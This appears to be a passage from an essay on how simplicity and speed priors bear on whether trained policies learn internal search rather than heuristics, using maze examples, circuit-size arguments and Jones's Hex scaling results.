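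A prior over behaviors does predict what a policy will do in new situations. Suppose two policies take the same routes through every maze in training but different routes through larger ones. In the invented example used earlier, breadth-first search takes 600 bits and the turning rules take 3,000. If no shorter program reproduces the turning rules' behavior, the prior favors finding the shortest route in mazes of every size, and so predicts that a trained policy will do well on larger mazes, as a searching policy would. But in mazes without loops, dead-end filling produces the same routes without comparing any, so even a successful prediction wouldn't show how the policy finds them.

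Comparing implementations requires measuring the length of the program itself. Carlsmith distinguishes two ways to do this. Hubinger's measure is the length of the code when the network's algorithm is rewritten in a language such as Python, which Carlsmith calls re-writing simplicity. Parameter simplicity, Carlsmith's other measure, depends on how many of its own parameters the network uses to encode the algorithm. He often prefers parameter simplicity because parameters are a resource that training has to allocate, and because it avoids an arbitrary choice of programming language.

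That choice matters for differences of this size. LeanChess's author, Dmitry Shechtman, switched from the original PC's processor to a later one with an instruction that does the work of eight others. Using that instruction in two places, along with its counterpart, shortened the program by at least 18 bytes, or 144 bits. A literal prior would give the shorter version more than 10^43 times the weight, although both versions do the same thing. Theorists often ignore such effects because any general-purpose language can imitate any other if the program begins with a translator of fixed length. But a translator could easily take 10,000 bits, as much as the planner. In a language with a built-in command for searching a tree, the planner would take very few bits.

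### How much of the world model each policy needs

The world model drops out of the comparison only if both policies need the same one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a result that supports this condition for policies that can achieve a wide range of goals. Their environments have a finite number of states, at least two actions and fixed probabilities of moving between states, and an agent can eventually get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state, receives a goal and follows a deterministic policy. A goal can require it to reach certain states in sequence, or offer a choice between such sequences.

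The theorem also assumes a minimum level of competence. For every goal of up to n steps, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1, it must succeed at least 90% as often. Richens and colleagues showed that anyone who can query such a policy with different goals can work out the environment's transition probabilities, which they call a world model, from its actions.

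To see how this works, imagine a slippery square where a step up succeeds with an unknown probability p. Someone gives the agent an either-or goal for 100 attempts, which it can achieve with at most 60 successes or with more than 60, and its first action commits it to one of these. A competent agent commits to the more likely one. If it chooses "more than 60" here, but "at most 70" when the threshold is 70, then p is probably between 0.6 and 0.7. For each transition, the estimate p̂ obeys

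|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If p is 0.5 and the agent is optimal for goals of up to 51 steps, the error is at most 0.1. For goals of up to 5,001 steps, it is at most 0.01. An agent with a δ of 0.9, which may succeed only a tenth as often as an optimal agent, reaches the 0.1 bound if it can handle goals of up to 501 steps. The guarantee is weak for rare events. For example, if p is 0.01, the bound for an optimal agent at 51 steps is about 0.02, which is twice p, so the agent might not have learned that the event can happen.

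The theorem puts a lower limit on the length of an amortized policy. The same fixed procedure extracts the world model from any policy that meets the conditions, so a description of the policy plus that procedure is a description of the model. The policy's shortest description can therefore be shorter than the model's by at most the length of the procedure. A policy that handles all these goals with learned rules must still encode the model's bits, even if it spreads them over thousands of rules and never predicts anything explicitly. In such cases W and Wₐ roughly cancel, which leaves the bits for the planner and objective to compare with the bits for the extra heuristics.

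Richens and colleagues noted that the theorem doesn't show that a policy uses its model to plan, only that the policy encodes it. They also left open what happens when the agent sees only part of the state, which *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses. The experiments by Richens and colleagues suggest that the theorem's conditions on competence are stricter than necessary. They trained agents in random environments with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply, but a simplified version of the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

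The result requires goals that take several steps. Richens and colleagues also proved that one can learn nothing about the transition probabilities from the policy of an agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes, so such an agent needs no world model in their sense. Many practical tasks lie between these cases because they take many steps but have only one goal.

For such tasks a policy can leave out much of the world. Christopher Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proposed with his co-authors that a model only has to be right about what matters for planning. Planners in reinforcement learning often use a value function v, which estimates how good each state is. They improve the estimate by Bellman updates, which replace a state's value with

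r + γ × (average of v over the possible next states),

where r is the immediate reward and γ a discount on later rewards. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if they give the same updates.

Suppose a step leads to square A or square B with equal probability, A is worth 4 and B is worth 8, and there is no immediate reward or discount. The update is 6. A model that predicts the step will always lead to square C, which is worth 6, gives the same update. It is wrong about where the step leads, but it needs no probabilities. A maze policy also needn't predict when the lamps on the walls will flicker. Grimm and his co-authors argued that simpler models of this kind can save memory and computation without reducing performance, and that the principle helps explain the success of systems such as MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns the model it plans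 with. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) develops the idea further.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) takes a similar view, noting that models may represent different parts of the world at different levels of abstraction, depending on what helps with prediction and decisions. A searching policy can also save bits this way, as MuZero illustrates, so value equivalence alone doesn't favor heuristics over search.

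Value equivalence is compatible with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, because how much a model can leave out depends on the number of goals. Suppose a value function is 1 at one state and 0 everywhere else, as it might be for an agent that only has to reach that state. With no immediate reward, the Bellman update is γ times the probability of moving to that state. A model that gives the right updates for every such function must therefore get every transition probability right, while a model for a single goal is much less constrained.

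Even a reduced model may contain more than an amortized policy needs. A planner has to predict well enough to compare its options, while a rule only has to pick the best one. A robot that plans how to cross a road needs to predict where the cars will be, and a model of traffic might take 100,000 bits. A rule to wait for a six-second gap might take 300 bits, including the means to estimate the gap. For this task, W − Wₐ is close to 100,000 bits, much more than a planner is likely to take, so a preference for short programs favors the rule. If the robot also has to catch buses, direct an ambulance through a jam and find the quietest time to repaint the lane markings, it needs a new rule for each task, while one traffic model could serve them all.

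## Different ways to charge a program for its running time

A program's length in bits leaves out the time a policy takes each time it acts. How much a penalty on that time disfavors search depends on how running time is converted into bits of program length. Researchers use the name "speed prior" for several different conversions. Under some of them, a million steps of search add about the same penalty as storing 13 moves of a maze route, while others rule the search out.

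### Solomonoff's prior and Schmidhuber's speed prior

Most of these priors modify one that ignores time. Imagine a computer that can run any program, reads its program one bit at a time, and gets each bit from a fair coin. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that amounts to the probability that such a computer prints something starting with a given string x. The coin produces a particular program p, of |p| bits, with probability 2^−|p|, so the prior is

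M(x) = Σ 2^−|p|,

where the sum covers every program whose output starts with x. This is a simplicity prior. Nobody can compute M exactly, because some programs run forever without printing x and no general method can identify them all.

Jürgen Schmidhuber objected that M gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. If a 500-bit program prints x after a trillion years, M(x) is still at least 2^−500. His paper *The Speed Prior* (2002) proposed a replacement based on the fastest way of computing data. He intended it for predicting observations, including the future of the universe, not for comparing policies.

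The construction, which he had already described in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, starts with a procedure called FAST that runs every possible program in phases. In phase i, FAST runs each program of length l, up to i bits, for 2^(i−l) steps. In phase 3, one-bit programs get four steps, two-bit programs get two and three-bit programs get one. Phase 4 doubles these allowances and adds the four-bit programs. A 10-bit program that needs 50 steps first finishes in phase 16, when it gets 64 steps, since phase 15 gives it only 32. In general, a program that needs t steps finishes in the first phase whose number is at least

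l + log₂ t.

This sum is the program's Levin cost, named after the mathematician Leonid Levin. The smallest Levin cost of any program that prints x is Kt(x). Levin's 1984 paper, available online as *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (2026), notes that trying candidate solutions in order of Kt is the fastest way to solve any search problem, up to a constant factor. A program's Levin cost is roughly the base-2 logarithm of the time that a blind search through all programs takes to reach that program and run it to the end.

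Schmidhuber then needed a rule for how quickly probability should fall with time. In the wording of Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, the total prior probability of everything that no method can compute within time t is at most inversely proportional to t. Each phase of FAST takes about twice as long as the one before, so he gave phase i a weight of 2^−i:

S(x) = Σᵢ 2^−i × (Σ 2^−|p| over the programs that print x in phase i).

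A coin-tossing procedure called GUESS produces the same prior and makes the charge easier to see. Toss a coin until it lands heads, and if this takes i tosses, allow 2^i steps. Then run a program, tossing the coin for each bit it reads and halving the remaining allowance each time. A program of l bits that runs for t steps can finish only if the first allowance was about 2^l × t, which has a probability of about 1/(2^l × t). The coin must also produce the right l bits, which has probability 2^−l. The program's total weight is therefore about

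2^−2l / t.

So Schmidhuber's prior charges for length twice and for the logarithm of time once.

### A version with a prediction guarantee

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proved this double charge, up to a constant factor, and proposed a variant that charges for length only once:

S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^−|p| / t(p, x),

where t(p, x) is the time that program p takes to print x. Each program's weight is 2 to the power of minus its Levin cost, so one extra bit and a doubling of running time both halve it. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) describes the speed prior as a monkey at a keyboard that types a maximum running time and then a program. Taken literally, the description fits the variant better than the original, because the monkey pays for the program's length only once.

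The variant keeps two properties of Schmidhuber's prior. Strings that no program can print within t steps have a total probability of at most 1/t. If one program prints ever longer stretches of a sequence within f(n) steps, programs whose running time grows faster than f(n) eventually contribute almost nothing.

Filan and his co-authors also proved a guarantee about prediction. Suppose that some process generates a sequence, and that an efficient program can estimate the process's probabilities to within a constant factor. ("Efficient" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length, which computer scientists call polynomial time.) A predictor that uses S_Kt then has an expected loss over n symbols that exceeds the loss L of a predictor who knows the true probabilities by at most

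2D + 2√(L × D),

where D grows only as fast as log n. If D were 14 after a million symbols, for example, and the ideal predictor made 10,000 errors, the S_Kt predictor would make at most about 780 more. If the sequence involves no chance, it makes only about log n errors in total.

For Schmidhuber's original prior, Filan and colleagues proved a similar result only for deterministic sequences. The double charge explains the difficulty with random ones. A record of 1,000 fair coin flips takes about 1,000 bits to store, so S_Kt gives it a weight somewhat below 2^−1,000, while the original prior gives it about 2^−2,000. This gap grows with the number of flips, so the proof no longer yields a useful bound. Filan and colleagues suspected that the guarantee itself fails for random sequences.

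Neither prior is practical to compute. Approximating the original takes time exponential in the string's length n, and their method for the variant takes doubly exponential time, roughly 2^(2^n). They also showed that no polynomial-time method can approximate either one closely. If one could, an efficient program could use it to generate a sequence by always printing the bit to which the prior assigns lower probability. The predictor would then be wrong on every bit, which contradicts the guarantee that it makes only about log n errors on such a sequence.

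### What alignment researchers call a speed prior

Hubinger's post *Musings on the Speed Prior* uses "the speed prior" for a whole class of priors. Some combine the size and depth of a circuit, and others combine description length with running time. Many priors in this class penalize time much more heavily than Schmidhuber's does. A commenter on another researcher's post objected that "the speed prior" already meant something specific, and preferred "a speed prior".

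A linear charge is a simple alternative that adds a fixed number of bits per step. It can apply to a program's average running time over a set of inputs or to its running time on the worst input. Paul Colognese made this distinction in *Deception?! I ain’t got time for that!*. Between two equally good programs, his max speed prior favors the one with less computation available on any input, and his average-case speed prior favors the one that uses less on average.

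A hard compute budget instead excludes any program that runs longer than a set limit and doesn't penalize running time below it. The matching measure in complexity theory is time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a string within a given time. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) distinguishes it from Levin's Kt, which trades program length against running time.

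Colognese also suggested ways to build such charges into training. Engineers could start with a small network and enlarge it only if it performs badly, which caps its computation. They could also let a network run several times on its own output and penalize the average number of runs, or attach an output layer to each hidden layer and penalize answers from later layers. Engineers would have to set these penalties by hand, and he noted that too small a penalty has no effect, while too large a penalty keeps the network from computing as much as the task needs.

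Not all of these charges define a probability distribution by themselves. A prior has to divide a total probability of 1 among all the programs it covers. Solomonoff's can do so because, if no program is the beginning of another, the values 2^−|p| add up to at most 1. Dividing each value by running time makes the total smaller, so Schmidhuber's prior and the variant also work. (All three can add up to less than 1, but rescaling fixes that.)

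A prior over programs cannot penalize running time alone, because its total weight would be infinite. A program can contain any amount of code that it never executes, so infinitely many programs finish within ten steps, and they would all get the same weight. A hard time limit has the same problem, because it treats all programs under the limit alike. Both need a length penalty as well, unless something else limits the number of programs. For example, the total penalty could be l + t/100 bits for a program of l bits that runs for t steps. A prior over the settings of a network with a million 16-bit parameters needs no length penalty, because the number of possible settings is finite (2^16,000,000).

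Circuit size works better for defining a distribution, because only finitely many circuits have a given number of gates. But the penalty per gate has to be large enough. In a circuit with 100 inputs and 1,000 gates, specifying one gate takes about 24 bits: four for its type and about ten for each of its two inputs. A penalty of one bit per gate would be far too small, because the number of circuits grows faster than the weight of each one falls as gates are added. With a penalty of about 24 bits per gate, circuit size is a kind of description length. Circuit depth defines a distribution only with extra conditions, because a circuit of fixed depth can contain any number of gates that don't affect the output. If every gate has two inputs and contributes to the output, the number of circuits of a given depth is finite but enormous, so the weight has to fall extremely fast as depth increases.

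### The maze under each charge

In the earlier comparison, which ignored running time, a stored route and a 1,000-bit breadth-first search were equally long programs when the route had about 631 moves. Now suppose the maze has 100,000 open squares and the search spends ten steps on each, or a million steps in total. The stored route takes one step per move.

Under Levin cost, a million steps add log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 20 bits to the search, which then costs 1,020. The stored route pays too, but only about nine bits, so a route of L moves costs

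1.58 × L + log₂ L.

The search and the stored route have equal totals at about 638 moves, only seven more than before. Schmidhuber's original prior penalizes search even less, because it counts the lengths twice. Under that prior, the total is 2,020 bits for the search and 3.17 × L + log₂ L bits for a stored route of L moves, so the two are equal at about 634 moves.

A linear charge of one bit per 100 steps adds 10,000 bits to the search. Including the small charge on the stored route, this raises the break-even point to about 6,900 moves. At one bit per million steps, the break-even point is about 632 moves. At one bit per step, it is about 387,000, so search never wins because the maze has only 100,000 squares. For programs that run for fewer than about 1,000 steps, a linear charge of one bit per 100 steps is smaller than the logarithmic charge.

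A cap of 10,000 steps excludes the search no matter how many bits it saves. The cap still permits the same search in mazes of up to 1,000 squares, or a policy that searches the nearest 1,000 squares and then follows a rule.

| Prior | Charge for a million steps | Break-even route | A distribution without an added length term? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff | None | about 631 moves | Yes |
| Schmidhuber's original | 20 bits, but length counts twice | about 634 moves | Yes |
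| Levin cost, as in Filan and colleagues | 20 bits | about 638 moves | Yes |
| Length plus one bit per 100 steps | 10,000 bits | about 6,900 moves | No |
| Length under a cap of 10,000 steps | Excluded | None | No |

The original speed prior therefore hardly disfavors search. Hubinger and colleagues' hypothesis that a time penalty disfavors search requires either a penalty that grows linearly with running time or a cap on running time.

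A linear charge also requires deciding what counts as one run. In an earlier example, breadth-first search took 600 bits and 5,000 operations per move, and the turning rules took 3,000 bits and 200 operations. Under Levin cost, search's 25 times longer running time adds log₂ 25 ≈ 4.6 bits relative to the rules, however many moves the policy makes, which is far less than the 2,400 bits it saves in length. At one bit per 100 operations, search adds 50 bits per move and the rules add two, so search has the lower total only for runs shorter than 50 moves.

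The result that slower programs eventually lose nearly all their weight doesn't apply here, because it requires the ratio between the running times to grow without limit, and that ratio stays at 25.

The penalty also depends on whether it applies to average or worst-case running time. Suppose a policy solves 99 of every 100 mazes in 5,000 steps each and searches for a million steps on the other one. Its average is about 15,000 steps, so at one bit per 100 steps, the average-case penalty is about 150 bits and the worst-case penalty is 10,000. A prior that penalizes average time can therefore put a much smaller penalty on a policy that relies on rules most of the time and searches only when the rules fail.

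### Why one bit per doubling

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave a reason for the logarithmic rate. Suppose a task requires a 1,000-bit program with some easily checked property. A 200-bit program could instead describe the property, try every 1,000-bit program until one passes the check, and run it. A pure simplicity prior favors this searcher by 800 bits. But the searcher may have to try 2^1,000 candidates, so its Levin cost is at least 1,200 bits. If the target were one bit longer, the number of candidates would double, adding one bit to the searcher's time charge and canceling the extra bit it avoids storing, so brute force gains nothing.

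With a weaker charge of one bit for every fourfold increase in time, the searcher's total is about 700 bits, and the prior favors it. Christiano concluded that the speed prior charges as little for running time as a prior reasonably can. A prior that charges less favors programs that do their own searching, and the inner search will then put more weight on speed than the prior did.

He also pointed out that this minimum is mild, since adding 100 bits to a program is penalized as much as letting it run 2^100 times longer. The exact balance between searching for a program and storing it holds only for brute-force search. If a smarter method can fill in a 1,000-bit program with 2^500 steps of local search, the searcher's time penalty is 500 bits, and it scores better than the stored program.

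The same is true of the maze. A program that tries every sequence of L moves examines 3^L of them. The base-2 logarithm of 3^L is 1.58 × L, which equals the number of bits in the stored route. Breadth-first search avoids this penalty by marking each square only once, however many routes lead to it. For a 631-move route, its time penalty is 20 bits instead of 1,000.

Christiano's balance also concerns a single answer, whereas a policy may have to produce many. Suppose it must solve 1,000 unrelated mazes with 20-move routes. Storing the routes takes about 31,700 bits. A 500-bit program that tries every sequence in every maze examines up to 1,000 × 3^20 sequences, which adds only about 42 bits to its Levin cost, or a few more if we count the steps needed to check each sequence. Even brute-force search therefore has a much lower Levin cost than storage, because the stored bits grow in proportion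 to the number of mazes while the logarithm of total time barely grows. A linear charge of one bit per 100 steps would instead add tens of billions of bits to the search program's total.

A hard limit on running time can also favor search if the limit is high. Christiano considered looking for the simplest program that has a desired property and finishes within time T. If T is large enough, that program will probably search for the simplest program with the same property and a shorter time limit, then run what it finds.

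### Search as a circuit

Priors based on circuits measure the size of the circuit rather than the number of steps. Like a transformer without weight sharing, a circuit needs a separate copy of a routine for each repetition, and it can't stop early when the maze is easy.

Breadth-first search can be written as a circuit. In each round, a square becomes marked if it is open and if it or one of its four neighbors was already marked. This takes four OR gates and one AND gate per square, in four levels. A ten-by-ten maze takes 500 gates per round. The longest possible route has 99 moves, so the whole circuit has about 49,500 gates and 396 levels. A neural network that works this way needs one layer for every step of the route.

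Repeated squaring is much shallower. It starts with an N-by-N matrix, where N is the number of squares in the maze. The entry in row i and column j is 1 if someone can get from square i to square j in at most one step, and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the matrix by itself, with AND in place of multiplication and OR in place of addition, checks for each pair of squares whether some square k is within one step of both. The result marks the pairs that are at most two steps apart. Each further squaring doubles the distance, so seven squarings cover 128 steps, enough for any ten-by-ten maze.

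Each squaring takes N³ AND gates and nearly as many OR gates, because it checks every square as a possible halfway point between every pair of squares. With 100 squares, that is about two million gates in eight levels. Seven squarings take about 14 million gates and 56 levels, roughly 280 times as many gates as breadth-first search and a seventh of the depth.

The difference is larger in the maze with 100,000 open squares. For a 638-move route, breadth-first search takes about 320 million gates and 2,550 levels. Repeated squaring takes only ten stages and 180 levels, but it needs about 2 × 10^16 gates and a matrix with ten billion entries. Depth therefore doesn't rule out long searches in a network with 100 layers, but the width that repeated squaring needs probably does.

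For a policy that only ever has to solve one maze, both measures favor storing the route. A circuit can ignore its input and output a route of any length as constants, with no gates and no depth. With many mazes, a circuit that stores the routes needs gates to tell the mazes apart. If it recognizes each ten-by-ten layout by checking all 100 squares, it uses 99 gates per layout, so 500 stored mazes already use as many gates as the breadth-first circuit, which solves every layout. A table that checked fewer squares could hold more mazes with the same number of gates.

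Charging for depth ranks the programs differently. A table of all 2^100 layouts needs up to about 107 levels, about seven to check the squares and up to 100 to combine the entries. Repeated squaring takes about 57 levels, including one to build the first matrix, to determine whether the exit is reachable. Choosing the next move also requires a matrix for every distance up to 99, which raises the total to about 200 million gates but adds only about ten levels. A charge on depth therefore favors this search over the complete table, although the search compares far more possibilities than breadth-first search does. It favors turning rules over both if the rules are accurate enough, since any rule that depends on 25 nearby squares needs at most about 30 levels.

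## When to store an answer and when to compute it

A maze policy that stores a route uses bits for it once, while a policy that searches uses time on every run. The question behind *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, a forum post about learned optimizers, is whether storing a useful fact takes fewer resources than deriving it each time.

The post compares two policies that both search. One stores a description of the goal that training rewards. The other stores a simpler goal and has to work out in every episode what training rewards, so it is shorter but slower. Which one a prior favors depends on how heavily it penalizes extra bits relative to extra running time.

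Suppose the fact takes 50 bits to store and a million steps to derive, and the policy otherwise runs for 5,000 steps. At one bit per 100 steps, deriving the fact adds a penalty of 10,000 bits, while storing it adds only 50. Under Levin cost, the derivation makes the run about 200 times longer, which adds only 7.7 bits, so deriving the fact has the smaller penalty. The post's author expected storage to have the smaller penalty at most reasonable exchange rates. Under Levin cost, that holds in this example only for facts of seven bits or fewer.

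The author's main reason was that a search has to consider several wrong candidates on the way to the right one. A better search considers fewer, but only because the computation needed to find good heuristics was already done during training. The author's evidence was that chess engines need an exponential increase in computing power to match a few years of programmers' improvements to their heuristics. But chess engines use those heuristics to search, so the comparison is better evidence for storing the knowledge that guides a search than for storing its answers. The author called the intuition vague and asked for other opinions.

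Memory between episodes can favor computing an answer over storing it in the policy from the start. Hubinger pointed out in *Musings on the Speed Prior* that a policy that can cache a derived fact is then penalized only for looking it up. If the policy takes a million steps to derive the fact once and uses it in 10,000 episodes, the derivation averages 100 steps per episode. At one bit per 100 steps, that is a penalty of one bit, compared with 50 bits for storing the fact from the start.

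Training can store the fact in this example because it is the same in every episode. It can't store the route through a new maze in advance, so it can only supply rules that work in many mazes. Whether to store or compute therefore also depends on how many different situations a policy faces.

### How variety favors search

Hubinger and colleagues built a simple model of this effect that measures optimization in bits. Each bit halves the set of remaining options, so picking the best of 1,024 plans takes ten bits. Reaching a given level of performance takes some minimum number of bits, which can come from tuning the policy during training or from the policy choosing among actions at run time.

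Let P be the bits of optimization that training applies, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. Let N be the number of different situations in the environment, each of which needs a completely different policy. The policy supplies x bits itself in whatever situation it meets, and f(x) is what training has to spend to produce a policy that can do this. Training divides the remaining P − f(x) bits among all N situations, while the policy applies all of x to the one it is in. Each situation therefore gets

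(P − f(x))/N + x.

Hubinger and colleagues assumed that training arrives at the x that maximizes this total. A little more run-time optimization adds one bit per situation for each bit of x. It also takes f′(x) bits away from tuning, which costs each situation f′(x)/N. The gain and the loss balance when

f′(x) = N.

If each extra bit of search ability is harder to build than the one before, f′(x) rises with x, and a larger N means more search.

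The paper does not specify f. As an invented example, suppose f(x) = 10x² and P = 10,000. Then f′(x) = 20x, so the best x is N/20, provided that f(x) is at most P.

| Situations (N) | Best x | Bits per situation with search | Bits per situation without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 500.5 | 500 |
| 200 | 10 | 55 | 50 |
| 2,000 | 31.6 | 31.6 | 5 |

With 20 situations, search adds only half a bit. With 200, it raises the total by five bits to 55, but heuristics still supply 45 of them, so anyone who examined such a policy would find mostly heuristics. With 2,000 situations, the formula gives x = 100, which would take 100,000 bits to build. Training can reach only x = √1,000 ≈ 31.6, which uses the whole budget and leaves nothing for tuning. In this example, that limit applies from about 632 situations onward.

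Hubinger and colleagues illustrated the model with evolution. Evolution directly tuned the rules that plants follow, and those rules have to be simple because evolution's optimization is spread across a very wide range of environments. Animals with nervous systems can also optimize on the spot, using what they perceive. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggested that training many narrow systems instead of one general system might make mesa-optimizers less likely, since each narrow system would face fewer situations.

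The result depends on the shape of f. A search routine may do nothing useful until most of it is in place. If training had to put 1,000 bits into search before getting any run-time optimization, search would be the better choice only above 200 situations. If f were a straight line, say 100x, training would put no bits into search below 100 situations and all of them into search above 100.

### Adding a charge for running time

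The model has no penalty for running time. The following extension, which Hubinger and colleagues did not make, subtracts a charge c for each bit of run-time optimization. The total becomes

(P − f(x))/N + (1 − c)x,

and the optimum moves to

f′(x) = N(1 − c).

In the example with 200 situations, a penalty of c = 0.5 cuts x from 10 to 5, and a penalty of 0.9 cuts it to 1. At c = 1 search disappears, however many situations there are. Any smaller penalty has the same effect on x as reducing N. A policy that faces 2,000 situations with a penalty of 0.9 does as much search as one that faces 200 with no penalty, so a moderate penalty only delays search until the tasks become more varied.

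The size of c depends on how efficient the search is and how the prior converts time into bits. Brute force must try 2^x options to supply x bits of optimization. Under Levin cost this adds about x bits, so if a bit of Levin cost offsets a bit of optimization, c is 1 and brute force never gives a net gain. Christiano's argument for the logarithmic rate gives the same one-to-one balance. For breadth-first search, c is only about 0.02 in the case of a 631-move route, because the time penalty is 20 bits and the route takes about 1,000 bits to specify.

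If the penalty is linear in the number of options tried, c is not a constant. At 0.01 bits per option, the penalty for brute force is 0.01 × 2^x bits. Beyond seven bits, each further bit of search raises the penalty by more than the one bit gained, regardless of N. A hard compute budget of 1,000 tries would cap brute force at about ten bits. Hubinger and colleagues noted that some maximum x must exist because the policy has limited computing power.

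### Where the model breaks down

N is the vaguest quantity in the model. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that an environment can be divided into situations at several levels, and suggested holding all the levels fixed except one. The choice of level can change the prediction a lot. If 2,000 mazes fall into 20 families, and one set of turning rules serves a whole family, then N is 20 rather than 2,000, and the predicted x falls from 31.6 to 1. Useful heuristics are rules that work in many situations, so assuming that every situation needs a completely different policy comes close to assuming that heuristics are useless.

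The model also assumes that the cost of building a search routine doesn't depend on N. This assumption could fail if, as a commenter objected, efficient search needs knowledge of its problems. If the routine needs new knowledge for each situation, its cost grows in proportion to N, as in f(x) = 0.5 × N × x². Then N cancels out, the best x is 1 at every N, and greater variety doesn't favor more search.

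A third assumption is that P stays the same whatever x is. But a policy that searches also takes longer in each training episode. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* gives a formula for this. If developers can afford T passes through the network and use k passes per episode, they get T/k episodes, and moving to k + 1 passes loses

T / (k(k + 1))

of them. With a million passes to spend, the second pass per episode costs 500,000 episodes and the eleventh about 9,000. In the toy model, suppose ten bits of run-time optimization double the length of an episode and so halve P to 5,000. With 200 situations, each one now gets (5,000 − 1,000)/200 + 10 = 30 bits, fewer than the 50 it would get without search. With 2,000 situations it gets 12 instead of 5, so search still pays.

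It is also unclear how to count bits. Under Hubinger and colleagues' forum post, one reader asked how many times gradient descent halves the search space, and another suggested using the fraction of all parameter settings that score at least as well as the trained network. If one setting in 1,024 does, training has supplied ten bits. But this measures selection among networks, while x measures selection among actions, and the formula adds the two as if they improved performance equally. It also leaves out any interaction between them. A heuristic that rules out bad moves makes a chess search much more effective, so tuning and search together can improve play by more than the sum of their separate effects.

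Because N and f are so loosely constrained, the model can't predict how much search a particular policy will contain. It does imply that, if two environments are otherwise alike, the one whose situations have less in common favors search more.

### What else the computation could do

In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Vendrov describes deep learning as adjusting the parameters of a fixed computation, with perhaps 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiply-adds per step and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Training optimizes for the best approximate solution that fits these limits. He argues that computation and memory used for search can't be used to run a better policy, so search has this drawback even if nothing penalizes running time below the limit.

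Vendrov agreed that the shortest program is usually some form of search when computation is unlimited. His extreme example was bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order. It is probably the shortest sorting procedure, but it takes 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten items. He thought people expect search in trained networks partly because human programmers favor short programs, since their time costs more than the computer's.

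His budget comes to five billion multiply-adds. A policy could use all of it on a single judgment, or score 100 plans with 50 million each. Splitting it makes sense only if 100 rough judgments beat one careful one. They probably do when a rough check is reliable, such as checking whether a proposed route reaches the exit of a maze, but probably not when a car has to steer around a bend, because the right steering angle follows almost directly from the policy's input.

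Vendrov made an exception for domains such as randomized mazes, where he thought a bias toward simplicity could be decisive. This fits the toy model, since N is large in those domains because rules learned in one situation don't help in the next. He and Hubinger's group therefore agree about such domains but differ over how common they are. For the opposite case, Vendrov cited AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program. He considered it superhuman in a very complex domain and thought it very likely doesn't evaluate many possibilities before acting.

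Wentworth replied in the comments that listing possible actions and evaluating their consequences is only brute-force search, which is very inefficient. Gradient descent, for example, gets almost none of its power from trying points directly, because the gradient gives the direction to move. He gave caching and problem relaxation as further examples.

Search efficiency makes a large difference under Vendrov's budget. In the earlier maze example, the budget allows about 1.4 multiply-adds for each of the 3.5 billion 20-move sequences. If the policy knows the halfway square, only 118,000 sequences remain, and it can use about 42,000 multiply-adds on each. So Vendrov's opportunity-cost argument rules out the first search but perhaps not the second. The argument is strong against enumeration, but its strength against other kinds of search depends on how much computation they need, which neither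 he nor Wentworth had measured.

### Measured exchange rates

Experiments on game-playing programs have measured how far additional training can reduce the computation needed at run time. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with pieces. The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9. He used the AlphaZero method, in which a tree search written by engineers improves on the moves the network proposes, and the network learns from the improved moves.

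All the networks trained with a search of 64 nodes, or roughly 64 positions examined per move. Jones then had snapshots of networks for the 9×9 board play with searches of one to 512 nodes. A network trained with ten times as much computation needed about a fifteenth as much at run time to play equally well. This was true even for searches of a single node, where the network plays without looking ahead.

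Jones was surprised, because he had expected improving play through run-time computation to take much less compute than improving it through training. His explanation was that run-time computation has to optimize for only one position, while training has to optimize for the whole distribution of positions. The toy model represents this difference by dividing by N.

The exchange rate is a ratio, so whether extra training saves computation overall depends on how many moves the policy will make. Suppose training takes 10^16 operations and each move takes a billion. Ten times as much training adds 9 × 10^16 operations and saves about 930 million per move, so it breaks even after roughly 100 million moves. A program that will play only a thousand games uses far less total computation if it searches more at each move instead of training longer.

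The Hex results also help show how to count situations. Jones found that the training computation needed for perfect play rose about sevenfold with each increase in board size, or about 118,000-fold from 3×3 to 9×9. Each cell is empty or holds one of two colors, so the number of ways to fill the board rises from about 20,000 to about 4 × 10^38. Training computation would have risen far more if each arrangement had needed its own tuning, so the networks must have relied on regularities that many positions share. The effective N is therefore tiny compared with the number of positions.

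*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* cites Jones as evidence that longer planning has diminishing returns, since a player with twice the computation wins only about two games in three. That figure is for training computation, with the size of the search held fixed, but Jones's exchange rate between training and search implies a similar figure for search. Ten times the training is worth about 500 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. At that exchange rate, doubling the run-time search is worth about 130 points, or a win rate of about 68%.

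None of this shows that a network learns to search internally, because engineers built the tree search around it. A heavily trained Hex network that plays well without the tree might rely on stored heuristics, or it might do some of the looking ahead itself. Small Hex boards are also unusual because programs can play them perfectly. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that later work on Connect Four and Pentago found a similar relation between strength and training computation, but that finding doesn't test the trade-off between training and search.

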